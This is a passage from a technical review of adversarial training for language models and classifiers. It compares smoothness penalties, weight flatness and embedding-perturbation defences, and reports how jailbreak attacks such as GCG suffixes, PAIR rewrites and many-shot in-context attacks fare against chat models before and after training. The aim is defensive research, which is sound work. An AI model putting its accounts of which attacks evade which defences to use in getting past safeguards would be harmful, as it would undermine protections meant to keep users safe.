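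The finding suggests that harmful requests, including successful jailbreaks, often lie on steep parts of the surface, where smoothing would help most. But some of this steepness is expected. A probability changes little with the input when it is near 0 or 1, so its slope is naturally largest for requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Hu and colleagues were building a detector for existing models and did not compare steepness before and after adversarial training.

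### Imposing smoothness directly

Smoothness could accompany robustness without causing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by penalising curvature during training in place of adversarial training, and measuring how much robustness resulted. Their method, CURE, adds the following penalty to the ordinary loss:

(1/h²) · ‖ ∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x) ‖²

The penalty is large when the gradient changes a lot over a short step hz. The step needs a finite length because many image networks are piecewise linear. The second derivatives of their raw scores are zero at almost every point, but the gradient changes from one piece to the next. Averaging over random directions z would penalise all curvature equally. To save computation, CURE concentrates on directions where the curvature is known to be high.

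The gradient tends to line up with the direction of greatest curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this alignment on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel). It averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

Qin and colleagues penalised non-linearity in a method called LLR. The training loss is

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ·g|

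where δ is the perturbation at which the linear prediction fails worst, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. They also reimplemented CURE and adversarial training, so as to compare all three under one strong attack that tries every wrong label in turn.

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each classifier labelled correctly when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

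| Smoothness penalty | Network | Attack | With the penalty | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CURE | ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| CURE | WideResNet-28×10 | PGD, 20 steps | 41.4 | 45.8 |
| CURE, reimplemented | WideResNet-28-8 | Every wrong label | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| LLR | WideResNet-28-8 | Every wrong label | 51.1 | 48.8 |
| LLR | WideResNet-40-8 | Every wrong label | 52.8 | 49.8 |

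Ordinary training left both networks in the first two rows with 0.0% accuracy, so CURE recovered between 83% and 93% of the accuracy that adversarial training achieved, and LLR slightly exceeded it. LLR led only under strong attack. Under a weaker attack, adversarial training on WideResNet-28-8 scored 56.8% and LLR scored 54.2%. Some of adversarial training's apparent advantage there was therefore due to the weakness of the attack, as one would expect if adversarial training left the loss surface more curved than LLR did.

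These results are strong evidence that smoothness causes robustness in image classifiers. If adversarial training protected a network mainly in some other way, imposing smoothness alone should have recovered much less of the robustness. The methods do partly resemble attacks, since LLR runs an inner search and CURE uses the gradient a short distance from the image, in a direction chosen for its high curvature. But LLR searches for the point where the loss is least linear, which need not be where it is highest, and neither method directly minimises the worst loss in the neighbourhood.

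Networks can also be designed to be smooth. Srinivas (2022) reports that networks designed for low curvature resist adversarial examples better, even without adversarial training. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates an upper limit on a network's curvature from the curvature of each layer. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the limit is the sum of the layers' own limits, which takes little enough compute to penalise during training. The limit can also be used to certify a radius around an input within which no attack can change the label.

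There is much less evidence for text models. SMART in effect penalises slope, but its gain on RTE was in accuracy on ordinary texts. Even for image models, the evidence that small slopes alone give robustness is doubtful. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that earlier gradient penalties had either produced little robustness on complex data or not been tested thoroughly against attacks. They also warn that a small gradient can obstruct gradient-based attacks while the network remains vulnerable.

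Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Enhancement of the Generalization and Robustness of Language Models*, perturb the embeddings with a single gradient step and pass the result through the network several times, switching off different units each time. They penalise disagreement between the outputs and update only the weights that matter most to the task. They find in a theoretical analysis that switching off units adds a penalty on the gradient with respect to the input, and that the selective updates flatten the loss. Since the method also trains on adversarial embeddings, we cannot tell from its overall results what a gradient penalty would achieve without them.

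None of these text studies repeats the CURE experiment by replacing the inner attack with a curvature penalty and then attacking the model through its text. The image results make it likely that smoothness protects a language model against embedding attacks within the radius, because the mathematics is the same as for images. They don't show how much smoothness helps against word swaps and suffixes, which can move embeddings outside the radius, unlike the attacks on images.

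### Random noise of equal size

Random perturbations provide another way to smooth the surface, and the expansion predicts how they differ from adversarial ones. A random vector is as likely to point up the slope as down it, so the slope term cancels on average. If the random vector has length ε and d coordinates, the average loss is about

L(x) + (ε²/2d) · tr(H)

where tr(H) is the sum of the eigenvalues of H. Random noise therefore leaves the slope unpenalised and penalises only the average curvature over all d directions. In the logistic example with an embedding of 768 numbers, random noise of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.000005 on average, whereas the adversarial perturbation raises it by 0.058, more than ten thousand times as much. To exert the same pressure on curvature in this example, the noise would have to be √768, or about 28, times as long.

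In practice, random noise can at least improve accuracy. In *PTP*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared it with PGD noise in prompt tuning, which trains extra vectors placed before the text and leaves the language model unchanged. Ordinary prompt tuning produced a loss surface with sharp crests, and both kinds of noise smoothed them. Random Gaussian noise raised BERT-Large's average score on the eight SuperGLUE language-understanding tasks by 1.65 points, and PGD noise raised it by 1.96. For RoBERTa-Large, the gains were 1.30 and 1.75.

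Adversarial noise did better than Gaussian noise for Chen and colleagues, as it did for Miyato and colleagues, but by much less than the expansion suggests for perturbations of equal length, possibly because the lengths were not equal. Chen and colleagues set the Gaussian noise by its standard deviation and capped the PGD noise at each coordinate. They also measured accuracy and training stability, not resistance to attack.

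Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) measured resistance to attack in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, but they added noise while the model was in use rather than during training. Their defence makes ten noisy copies of the embeddings of the user's request and chooses each of the first 20 tokens of the answer by a vote across the copies. The model then continues the answer from those tokens without noise. Voting smooths the model's behaviour because an attack prompt succeeds only if it works on many of the noisy copies. In the results below, the noise changed the length of each token's embedding but not its direction.

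On Vicuna-13B, stored GCG prompts succeeded 94% of the time without the defence, 9% with noise of standard deviation 0.8 and 2% with noise of 1.0. PAIR's success rate fell less, from 84.1% to 50% with noise of 0.4 and to 30.4% with noise of 1.0. The strongest noise also reduced the score on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, from 47% to 27.5%.

GCG's suffixes evidently depend on precise embedding values more than PAIR's rewritten requests do. This fits the idea that GCG exploits narrow features of the loss surface that smoothing would remove. However, the prompts came from a public collection, and an attacker who took the noise into account might do better. The experiment also can't show whether a model trained on random noise would be robust without the voting.

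### Flatness in the weights

Some researchers instead explain resistance to text attacks by the flatness of the loss surface over the model's weights. This is a separate claim, and adversarial training alone gives little reason to expect such flatness, because Yamada and colleagues showed that it can make that surface sharper.

Flatness in the embeddings and flatness in the weights are related. For a linear score w·x, an embedding perturbation of length ε lowers the score by at most ε‖w‖, and a weight perturbation of length ρ lowers it by at most ρ‖x‖. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low throughout a neighbourhood, fixes ρ. The largest drop from a weight perturbation, ρ‖x‖, then does not depend on the length of w, so the method does not directly penalise the model's sensitivity to x, which is ‖w‖.

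Adversarial weight perturbation, a similar method developed for image classifiers, sets the perturbation size ρ to a fraction η of the weight norm ‖w‖. The largest drop in the score is then η‖w‖‖x‖, the same as from an embedding perturbation of length η‖x‖. This correspondence is only approximate in a deep network, but it shows how training against weight perturbations can also reduce sensitivity to the input.

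Flooding, which Liu and colleagues applied to BERT, involves no perturbation at all. It replaces the training loss J with |J − b| + b, where b is a small positive number called the flood level. Above b, training lowers the loss as usual. Below b it reverses direction and raises the loss, so the loss hovers around b. One step down followed by one step up, each with learning rate r, moves the weights by approximately

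−(r²/2) ∇‖∇J‖²

which is a small step towards a shorter gradient with respect to the weights, and so towards a flatter region. The derivation treats successive batches of data as having the same loss function, which is only roughly true. Liu and colleagues' version, Flooding-X, sets b near the training loss at which the gradients from different batches stop agreeing, which they take as a sign of overfitting.

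The table shows accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | PGD | FreeLB | Flooding-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 10.8 | 16.6 | 15.4 | 34.9 |
| IMDB | 24.5 | 26.3 | 29.5 | 40.5 |
| AG News | 20.5 | 37.2 | 32.3 | 42.4 |
| QNLI | 5.3 | 28.1 | 23.3 | 27.9 |
| MRPC | 6.4 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 19.9 |

Flooding-X had the highest accuracy on every dataset except QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, where PGD was 0.2 points ahead. Its clean accuracy was at least as high as ordinary BERT's, and it took hardly more computing time. PGD also did better on AG News against BERT-Attack, another word-substitution attack, scoring 32.8% to Flooding-X's 27.4%.

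This result suggests that robustness against word swaps does not require adversarial perturbations. One possible reason is that the loss is flat with respect to the weights, but Liu and colleagues argue for this flatness from the derivation and do not measure it. They plot the loss surface with respect to the input, where Flooding-X was the smoothest of the methods they compared. Preventing the loss from reaching zero also stops the model from becoming extremely confident, and all three of their attacks use the model's scores to choose words. Less overfitting, a smoother response to embeddings or a change in those scores could each explain part of the gain.

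Xu and colleagues perturbed both the weights and the embeddings. Before computing each update, their program moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss (η = 0.00001) and perturbs the embeddings as FreeLB does. Adding the image researchers' form of weight perturbation to FreeLB gave accuracies under TextFooler of 14.8% on SST-2, 32.0% on AG News and 18.8% on IMDB. FreeLB++ alone gave 13.3%, 28.2% and 15.8%, which is 1.5 to 3.8 points lower.

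Their own variant, MAWP, reached 31.3% on SST-2 and 36.0% on IMDB, but on AG News it scored 31.4%, no better than the simpler combination. The gaps narrowed when they restricted the attack to substitutions that preserve meaning. On SST-2, MAWP then scored 41.5%, the simpler combination 35.4% and FreeLB++ 33.8%. MAWP also accumulates its weight perturbations and subtracts them from the weights at each update, which pushes the weights further in a direction that lowers the loss. Its larger gains may come from this change to the optimisation rather than from flatness.

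Training methods that aim for flat weights can make BERT harder to attack through text, but neither study shows that flat weights are the cause. Showing this would require measuring the flatness of the weight loss surface, varying it while holding the input loss surface fixed, and finding that robustness changes with it. Liu et al. and Xu et al. instead report changes in the input loss surface, so their results are consistent with the weight methods working by making the model less sensitive to changes in its embeddings.

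### Beyond the radius

The training objective limits the loss only within ε of the training texts. Suppose ε is 0.1, and the loss rises at a rate of 0.1 per unit of distance within that radius and at a rate of 5 beyond it. The worst loss within the radius is only 0.01 above the clean loss, so there is almost nothing left for training to penalise. A perturbation of length 0.2 raises the loss by 0.51, but measurements within the radius cannot detect this steeper rise.

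A global bound on curvature, like the one in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, limits how much the loss can rise at larger distances. If no eigenvalue of H exceeds λ anywhere, a perturbation of any length r raises the loss by at most ‖g‖r + ½λr². This bound loosens quickly because its second term grows with r². Adversarial training doesn't guarantee any such λ, so protection beyond the training radius depends on whether the network stays smooth there.

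Xu and colleagues found some evidence that the smoothing extends to the distances that word swaps cover. They used TextFooler to alter SST-2 sentences until the classifier was close to changing its label, then compared the internal vectors for the original and altered sentences at each of BERT's layers. The differences at the embedding layer were similar for nearly all of the training methods, but the more robust models generally had smaller differences in the deeper layers, especially the last few. The first set of altered sentences targeted ordinary BERT, which put that model at a disadvantage, so the researchers also generated sentences against each model separately. The differences for the model trained with MAWP were still relatively small.

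The more robust models responded less to real word swaps, even though no limit on the perturbation guaranteed this. This could be because the loss surface stays smooth well beyond ε, because the model became less sensitive in general, or because the perturbation radius was already large enough to include the substituted words.

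## Whether the perturbations cover nearby words

Suppose the ball of radius ε around a text's embeddings contains the embeddings of every text the attacker could substitute. Then no word swap can raise the loss above its maximum in the ball, which is the value that training minimises. The loss doesn't have to be smooth for this argument to hold, but the ball must be large enough to contain the substitutes, and the inner attack must find a point where the loss is close to its maximum.

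The radius needed to cover word substitutions depends on whether the limit applies to the whole text or to each token. If one limit applies to the whole text, replacing k words with substitutes at distance d moves the text by √k · d. Li and colleagues allow 13 changed words in an average news story of 44 words, so covering substitutes at distance 1 takes a radius of 3.6. They allow 20 in an average film review of 208 words, which takes a radius of 4.5. With a separate limit for each token, as in CAT, a radius of 1 would cover any number of these substitutions.

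### Distances between embeddings

Qu, Kong and colleagues (2021) report in *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT* that the average Euclidean distance between BERT's token embeddings is under 2. An attacker's substitutes are probably closer than that to the words they replace, because words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the distance from each token to its nearest neighbor in BERT-tiny, a two-layer version of BERT with 128-dimensional embeddings. Measured as the largest difference in any one coordinate, the median distance is 0.106 and the minimum is 0.030. The Euclidean distance is between 1 and √128 (about 11.3) times as large, so its median is between 0.11 and 1.2. If the differences are spread over the coordinates like Gaussian noise, the median Euclidean distance is about 0.4.

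If standard BERT is similar, a radius of 0.01 reaches no other token, and a radius of 0.1 reaches few, even when the whole perturbation falls on one word. A radius of 1 could cover six simultaneous swaps, each at a distance of 0.4, which is about half the number Li and colleagues allow on a news story.

Comparisons like this give only order-of-magnitude estimates. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) measures distances for typos, synonyms and antonyms. It cautions that a token swap changes one position, while a perturbation ball allows changes at every position at once.

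That difference matters, because a ball can contain points that raise the loss as much as real swaps do without containing the swaps. Suppose each substitute lies at distance 1 in a random direction, and the attacker picks the best of 50 for each word. In 768 dimensions, the best one has a cosine of about 0.08 with the gradient. If every token in a 44-token story has a gradient of the same length, 13 such swaps raise the loss, to first order, as much as an adversarial perturbation of total length 13 × 0.08/√44, or about 0.16. This estimate is rough, because real substitutes do not lie in random directions and the loss is not linear over such distances. If coverage only means that the ball contains equally harmful points, it is hard to distinguish from smoothing, since in both cases training protects the model by limiting how fast the loss rises. Coverage leads to different predictions from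 smoothing only in the stricter version, where the ball contains the substitutes themselves.

### Radius and robustness in classifiers

Li and colleagues tested eleven defences for BERT under the same attack limits. They also developed FreeLB++, which drops FreeLB's limit on the perturbation's length and takes more steps (30 for AG News and 10 for IMDB). The table shows percentage accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts from each dataset.

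| Training | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 19.1 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| PGD | 24.8 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++ did not lower accuracy on unaltered texts, scoring 95.1% on AG News against 94.5% for ordinary BERT. Its large lead under TextFooler would be expected if a larger search region covers more nearby words, but a change in the model's confidence could also produce a lead by making an attack that relies on the model's probabilities less effective.

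Li and colleagues also varied the radius directly on AG News.

| Radius | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
| No limit | 45.2 | 45.3 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

PGD gained nearly all of its protection between radii of 0.01 and 0.1, where the ball probably contains few other words. Between 0.1 and 1, it gained only 1.6 points under TextFooler. This is hard to explain under the strict version of coverage and fits the equal-damage version better. FreeLB, however, gained most between 0.1 and 1, as strict coverage would predict.

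The last two rows are identical because t steps of size α can move the embeddings by at most tα, so a radius of 1 has no effect if tα is below 1. The perturbations in this experiment therefore probably never exceeded a total length of 1, and even the "no limit" models did not train on a region that contained 13 typical swaps.

Under BERT-Attack, FreeLB++ did slightly worse than FreeLB on AG News (41.8% against 43.9%). That two-point gap on 1,000 stories could be chance, but FreeLB's accuracy under this attack didn't rise with the radius either. BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions of which words fit the context, while TextFooler takes them from a table of word vectors. BERT's substitutes might lie further from the original words in the embedding space, which would explain the result on AG News but not the one on IMDB, where FreeLB++ beat FreeLB by 18 points under the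 same attack with only 10 steps.

How much FreeLB++ helps also varies between datasets. *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested it on MR, a collection of short film reviews. FreeLB++ raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler only from 13.8% to 16.4%, and lowered it from 5.8% to 3.8% under TextBugger, which also misspells words.

### Why too many steps hurt

Coverage does not seem to be the whole explanation, because enlarging the region eventually makes the model less robust. Li and colleagues found that accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD without a length limit, then declined. Accuracy on unaltered texts peaked at five steps for both. They suggest that long searches produce examples too unlike the original text to be useful.

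Formento and colleagues ran FreeLB++ on a news story for about 30 steps, then replaced each perturbed embedding with the closest token. "Already lost out on" became "strong lost partners love", and other words turned into unrelated fragments. The perturbed embeddings had drifted to other tokens, and nothing ensured that these tokens preserved the meaning. Training then requires the model to give the original label to something close to a different, often meaningless, text. Formento and colleagues also report that training with enough steps to cause frequent token changes made the defence worse. They chose a large step size of 5 for the example, so it does not show how common this drift is in ordinary training.

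This is a problem for the strict version of coverage because, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a ball large enough to reach a word's synonyms can also contain many points that aren't near any sensible substitute. The inner attack searches for the point with the highest loss, whether or not that point is near a synonym.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, offer a different explanation, which is that a long search carries examples too far across the decision boundary. They trained a classifier only on SST-2 sentences that word swaps had pushed across the boundary of an earlier model, keeping the original labels. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on this training data but about 15% on ordinary test sentences. Guessing between the two labels would give about 50%, so the model had mostly learned to reverse them. When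 they restored the last changed word in each training sentence, which moved it back across the boundary, training gave about 93% test accuracy.

The comparison with embedding training is imperfect because the altered sentences were fixed in advance. Embedding training computes a new attack against the current model at every step, so the model can't defend against it by learning one fixed reversal. The two explanations are also compatible, since a perturbation may cross the boundary as it moves toward another word.

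The decline does not always occur, either. In Zhu, Gu and colleagues' experiments, raising FreeLB++ from 30 to 50 steps barely changed accuracy under TextFooler, which went from 45.6% to 45.5% on SST-2 and from 49.8% to 50.2% on IMDB. Accuracy on unaltered SST-2 sentences fell from 93.4% to 92.0%.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues, in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, enlarged the steps instead of adding more of them. On SST-2, robustness rose and ordinary accuracy fell as the steps grew, until training failed to converge. Approximating the loss as linear over each step, they split the training loss into the clean loss plus the increases from the individual steps:

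- PGD: L(x) + (1/α) Σ ‖δᵢ‖²
- FreeLB: L(x) + (1/α) Σ [(k − i + 1)/k] ‖δᵢ‖²

Here δᵢ is the change made at step i out of k. FreeLB averages over all the steps, so it gives later changes less weight. The weights add up to k for PGD and (k + 1)/2 for FreeLB, so PGD gives the changes almost twice as much total weight for the same number of steps. That would help explain why PGD reached its peak in fewer steps in the benchmark, and this explanation does not depend on which words the ball contains.

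### Regions spanned by synonyms

One can test coverage more directly by training on a region built from the substitutes themselves. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) does this with a method called ASCC. For a word with substitutes w₁ to wₙ, the region contains every weighted average of their embeddings,

λ₁e(w₁) + … + λₙe(wₙ), with every λ ≥ 0 and the λs adding up to 1.

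This region is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the substitutes. The paper argues that a training region should include every permitted substitute but otherwise be as small as possible, because an overly large region produces needlessly complicated perturbations that hinder learning. It should also be continuous and convex, so that gradient steps can search it.

The hull is much tighter than a ball. Nine points span at most eight dimensions, while a ball in BERT's embedding space extends in all 768. If the loss is linear across the hull, it is highest at a corner, which is a real word, whereas the worst point in a ball is generally not a word.

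*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) presents a related method, DNE. It samples points from the hull, using a distribution that controls how close they tend to be to the corners, and also searches an expanded hull for damaging points. Its word lists start from a word's eight nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, which is first corrected with the intention of leaving only synonyms close together.

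Li and colleagues tested both methods on AG News, first with the attacker's synonym list and then with a list from a different set of word vectors. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. The table shows accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| Method | TextFooler, same list | TextFooler, different list | TextBugger, same list | TextBugger, different list |
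| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 28.2 |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 44.2 | 37.0 |

Ordinary BERT scored 19.1% under TextFooler, so DNE lost 63% of its gain when the lists differed, and ASCC lost 54%. The perturbations protect a classifier, but the protection depends heavily on whether they cover the words the attacker uses. Zhu, Gu and colleagues found no advantage under TextFooler. On IMDB, ordinary BERT kept 30.7% accuracy, compared with 22.2% for ASCC and 14.9% for DNE. Both methods also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by about five points.

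FreeLB++ uses no synonym list, but it reached 51.5% under TextFooler on AG News, more than either hull method did with the attacker's own list. I think this is the best evidence in the benchmark that perturbation training does more than cover substitutes. However, the methods differ in other ways, and Li and colleagues tuned their own method for the benchmark while mostly keeping the published settings for the others.

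*SemRoDe* provides further evidence that a classifier need not train on the attacker's exact words. Formento and colleagues trained on word-swapped texts with a penalty on the difference between the model's internal features for original and altered texts. Accuracy on MR under TextFooler was 38.2% with substitutes from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, and 39.0% with TextFooler's own substitutes. Adding TextFooler's altered texts to the training data without the penalty gave 11.8%, below ordinary BERT's 13.8%. Penalizing the model's response to swaps mattered much more here than the choice of word list.

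Moving the centre of the ball seems to help. Zhu, Gu and colleagues added training texts with several words swapped, stopping just short of the decision boundary, and perturbed the embeddings of both these and the originals. Under the TextBugger attack on SST-2, a single gradient step around the original texts raised accuracy from 38.5% to 39.6%, a gain of 1.1 points. Training that included the swapped texts without perturbations gave 44.4%, and adding the single step raised this to 49.0%, a gain of 4.6 points. The difference between these gains is uncertain because there were only 872 test sentences, but it is in the direction we would expect if covering nearby words matters.

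### Added and rewritten text in chat models

A perturbation in the ball can represent a word swap, because a swap moves an existing embedding to a new position. However large the ball is, though, it contains no equivalent of a GCG suffix, because the suffix adds tokens and CAT perturbs only the embeddings already in the prompt.

The radii that Xhonneux and colleagues used, between 0.05 and 0.3 of the average embedding length M, are also too small to cover most replacements. Two embeddings of length M whose cosine similarity is c lie M√(2 − 2c) apart. They need a cosine of at least 0.9987 to be within 0.05M of each other, 0.995 to be within 0.1M, and 0.955 to be within 0.3M. Tokens with different meanings are unlikely to be that similar, so most of the balls probably contain no other token.

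If CAT worked only by covering nearby words, it would also give no protection against PAIR or against an in-context attack that puts 64 examples of compliant answers before the request. Xhonneux and colleagues tested both attacks on 40 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded, before and after CAT.

| Model | PAIR, before | PAIR, after | In-context, before | In-context, after |
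| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | 27.5 | 15 | 42 | 0 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 40 | 40 | 85 | 0 |
| Mistral | 90 | 77.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Zephyr | 87.5 | 10 | 97.5 | 0 |

The results against PAIR are roughly what coverage predicts for Phi-3-Mini and Mistral, but far better for Zephyr. The in-context attack stopped working on all four models. No point in the training balls corresponds to a request preceded by 64 examples, so some other change in the models must explain why that attack failed.

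Coverage may still explain why protection against rewriting is uneven, which is a reason to train on text attacks as well, as *MixAT* (2025) does. For suffixes, Fu and Wang argue formally that robustness to perturbed embeddings carries over to jailbreak prompts, even if those prompts lie outside the perturbation ball.

### The correlation between embedding attacks and GCG

Xhonneux and colleagues also checked whether the models that resist embedding attacks better also resist GCG better. They trained variants of Gemma with CAPO and measured the loss each attack achieved, where a higher loss means the harmful answer remained less likely. The two losses had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075). They conclude that robustness to embedding attacks can serve as a reliable stand-in for robustness to text attacks.

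This correlation and p-value are consistent with only four models. With four points, the usual two-sided test gives p = 1 − |r|, so r = 0.9925 gives exactly 0.0075. With r = 0.99, three points would give a p-value of about 0.09, five about 0.001 and seven about 0.00002. Xhonneux and colleagues describe training seven variants with different radii and values of β, so they apparently left some of them out of the correlation.

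With so few points, one extreme model can produce almost the whole correlation. Suppose four models had losses of 0, 1, 2 and 30 under the embedding attack and 2, 1, 0 and 30 under GCG. The correlation would again be 0.99, although the order of the first three models is reversed. The GCG losses in the radius experiment ran from near 0 to about 15, so one model could account for almost all of the correlation there too.

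Also, the variants differ mainly in how strong their training was. A larger radius or a smaller β could make the model more resistant to both attacks by covering nearby words, by making it less sensitive to its input, or by making it more likely to refuse. The paper's account of the radius experiment is also inconsistent. The main text associates larger radii with more robustness and less usefulness, whereas the appendix describes GCG loss falling and exam scores rising as the radius grows.

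The correlation suggests that one could use the embedding attack, which takes little compute, to choose between settings for this model and training method. Testing whether the perturbations cover nearby words would require models that are equally robust to embedding attacks but have different perturbation radii relative to the distances between their tokens, so that only some of the perturbation balls contained the attacker's words.

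## A theory from in-context linear regression

Fu and Wang propose a mechanism that does not depend on the attack lying inside the perturbation ball. They replace the chat model with a network simple enough to solve on paper, train it on perturbed embeddings, and prove an upper limit on its error when an attacker changes its inputs rather than its embeddings. The limit falls as the training radius grows, and they take this to explain why continuous adversarial training defends against jailbreaks. In their equations, the trained network responds less to the examples in its prompt, which is a form of shrinkage.

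### A regression problem in place of a chat

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Here the task is linear regression. Each prompt contains N examples, each an input vector xᵢ with its label yᵢ, followed by an unlabeled query x_q. The labels are yᵢ = s·xᵢ, where s is a hidden vector that differs for every prompt, and the network has to predict s·x_q. If the inputs have one coordinate and s = 2, the examples might be (1, 2) and (−3, −6), and the right answer for a query of 0.5 is 1.

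The network consists of an embedding matrix W and one layer of linear self-attention, which omits the softmax that ordinary attention uses to turn similarities into weights that sum to one. Once trained, it predicts

ŷ = (v/N) Σ yᵢ (Wxᵢ)ᵀ K (Wx_q)

The matrix K, called the key–query block, defines the similarity between each example's embedding and the query's. The network weights each example's label by this similarity, adds up the weighted labels, and scales the sum by the number v.

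| In a chat model | In the theory |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt | N labelled examples and a query |
| Token | Input vector xᵢ |
| Embedding matrix | W, which turns xᵢ into Wxᵢ |
| Perturbation during training | A vector of length up to ε added to each Wxᵢ |
| Adversarial suffix | Changes of length up to ρ to the last M inputs |
| Harmful answer | A large squared error on the query |

Fu and Wang defend the analogy by noting that a chat model's embedding step is also a matrix multiplication if each token is written as a column with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Replacing a token with any other then moves its input vector by √2, however different their meanings, so an attack with ρ = √2 can make every possible replacement in the suffix. The theorem does not require ε to be large enough to cover those replacements in embedding space.

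Fu and Wang's attack is a looser match for a GCG suffix. It perturbs the last M of the N examples already in the prompt, so the prompt never gets longer, whereas a GCG suffix adds tokens. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which introduced this kind of attack, instead appends M perturbed examples to the N clean ones. Fu and Wang's training also leaves the query unperturbed, while CAT perturbs the harmful request itself.

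### How the radius becomes a ridge penalty

The training loss is the squared error under the worst perturbation, which has no convenient formula. Fu and Wang therefore minimise an upper bound on it, the surrogate loss. In the general form of the network, a perturbation can enter the prediction in two places, so the perturbed prediction expands into four parts: one with no perturbation, two with a perturbation in one place, and one with perturbations in both. Applying the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) twice bounds the squared error by a weighted sum of four squares, each of which has a simple upper bound.

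Two of the four contain a weight that starts at zero. Fu and Wang prove that it stays there if training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, which leaves

2 · E[(clean error)²] + 2ε² · Tr(Λ) · v² · E‖KWx_q‖²

Here Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its trace, Tr(Λ), is the sum of their variances and equals the average squared label. The trace appears because a perturbed example affects the prediction in proportion to its label. The second term penalises large weights in the attention layer, and the penalty grows with the square of the radius.

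A squared error plus a penalty on squared weights is ridge regression. In one dimension, it adds a constant λ to the denominator of the least-squares slope, much as the output penalty did in Altinisik and colleagues' one-weight model, so a larger λ gives a smaller slope. The solution for the network has the same structure:

v WᵀKW = Wᵀ ( WΓΛWᵀ + Tr(Λ)ε²I )⁻¹ WΛ

where Γ = ((N + 1)/N)Λ + (Tr(Λ)/N)I, which approaches Λ as the number of examples grows. The term Tr(Λ)ε²I plays the part of λ. It enlarges the matrix that the formula inverts, and so makes the prediction smaller.

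Suppose the inputs have one coordinate with variance 1, there are many examples, and the embedding multiplies each input by w. Training then multiplies the correct prediction by

1 / (1 + ε²/w²)

With w = 1, this multiplier is 0.8 for ε = 0.5 and 0.5 for ε = 1. For the query whose correct answer is 1, the network therefore predicts 0.8 or 0.5. If an attacker changes one of the examples, the prediction moves only 0.8 or 0.5 times as far as it would without adversarial training. The network has only one number to adjust, so it becomes less accurate as it becomes less sensitive.

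With several coordinates, the shrinkage is greater where the embedding is weaker, because a perturbation of fixed length is larger relative to the signal there. For example, if two independent coordinates each have variance 1 and the embedding multiplies them by 1 and 0.2, the shrinkage factors at ε = 0.5 are 0.67 and 0.07, so the network almost stops using the second coordinate.

### What the bound rewards

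The main theorem concerns the robust risk, which is half the squared error under the worst suffix attack, averaged over prompts. Let σᵢ be the singular values of the trained embedding matrix and σ_min the smallest of them. If the embeddings have no more coordinates than the inputs (d ≤ d₀), then

robust risk ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The condition on d is not a serious obstacle under the one-hot reading, because vocabularies have tens of thousands of entries and embeddings have a few thousand coordinates. The fraction falls as ε rises with the singular values fixed.

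One step of the proof appears to omit a factor of M. It multiplies the squared length of M labels by the squared effect of M perturbations, each of length up to ρ, but includes only one factor of M. The term should then be M²ρ²/N². The corrected bound still falls with ε, but it no longer implies that an attacker who changes every example becomes harmless when the prompt is long.

A more damaging problem is that the proof drops the only term in the clean squared error that makes an accurate network score better than an inaccurate one. This error equals the mean squared prediction, minus twice the mean product of prediction and label, plus the mean squared label, and the proof drops the middle term. The upper bound is still valid because that term can only lower the risk, but the sum of the remaining terms is smallest for a network that always predicts zero.

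The one-coordinate example is simple enough that we can compare the bound with the actual risk. Fu and Wang do not make this comparison, but we can make it using only their formulas. In the table below, w is 1, there are many examples, and the attacker can change a fifth of them by up to ρ = 1. The third column gives the largest shift the attacker can cause, as a share of the correct answer. The last column uses M²ρ²/N² and keeps the exact constants.

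| ε in training | Multiplier | Largest shift | Risk without attack | Risk under attack | Upper bound |
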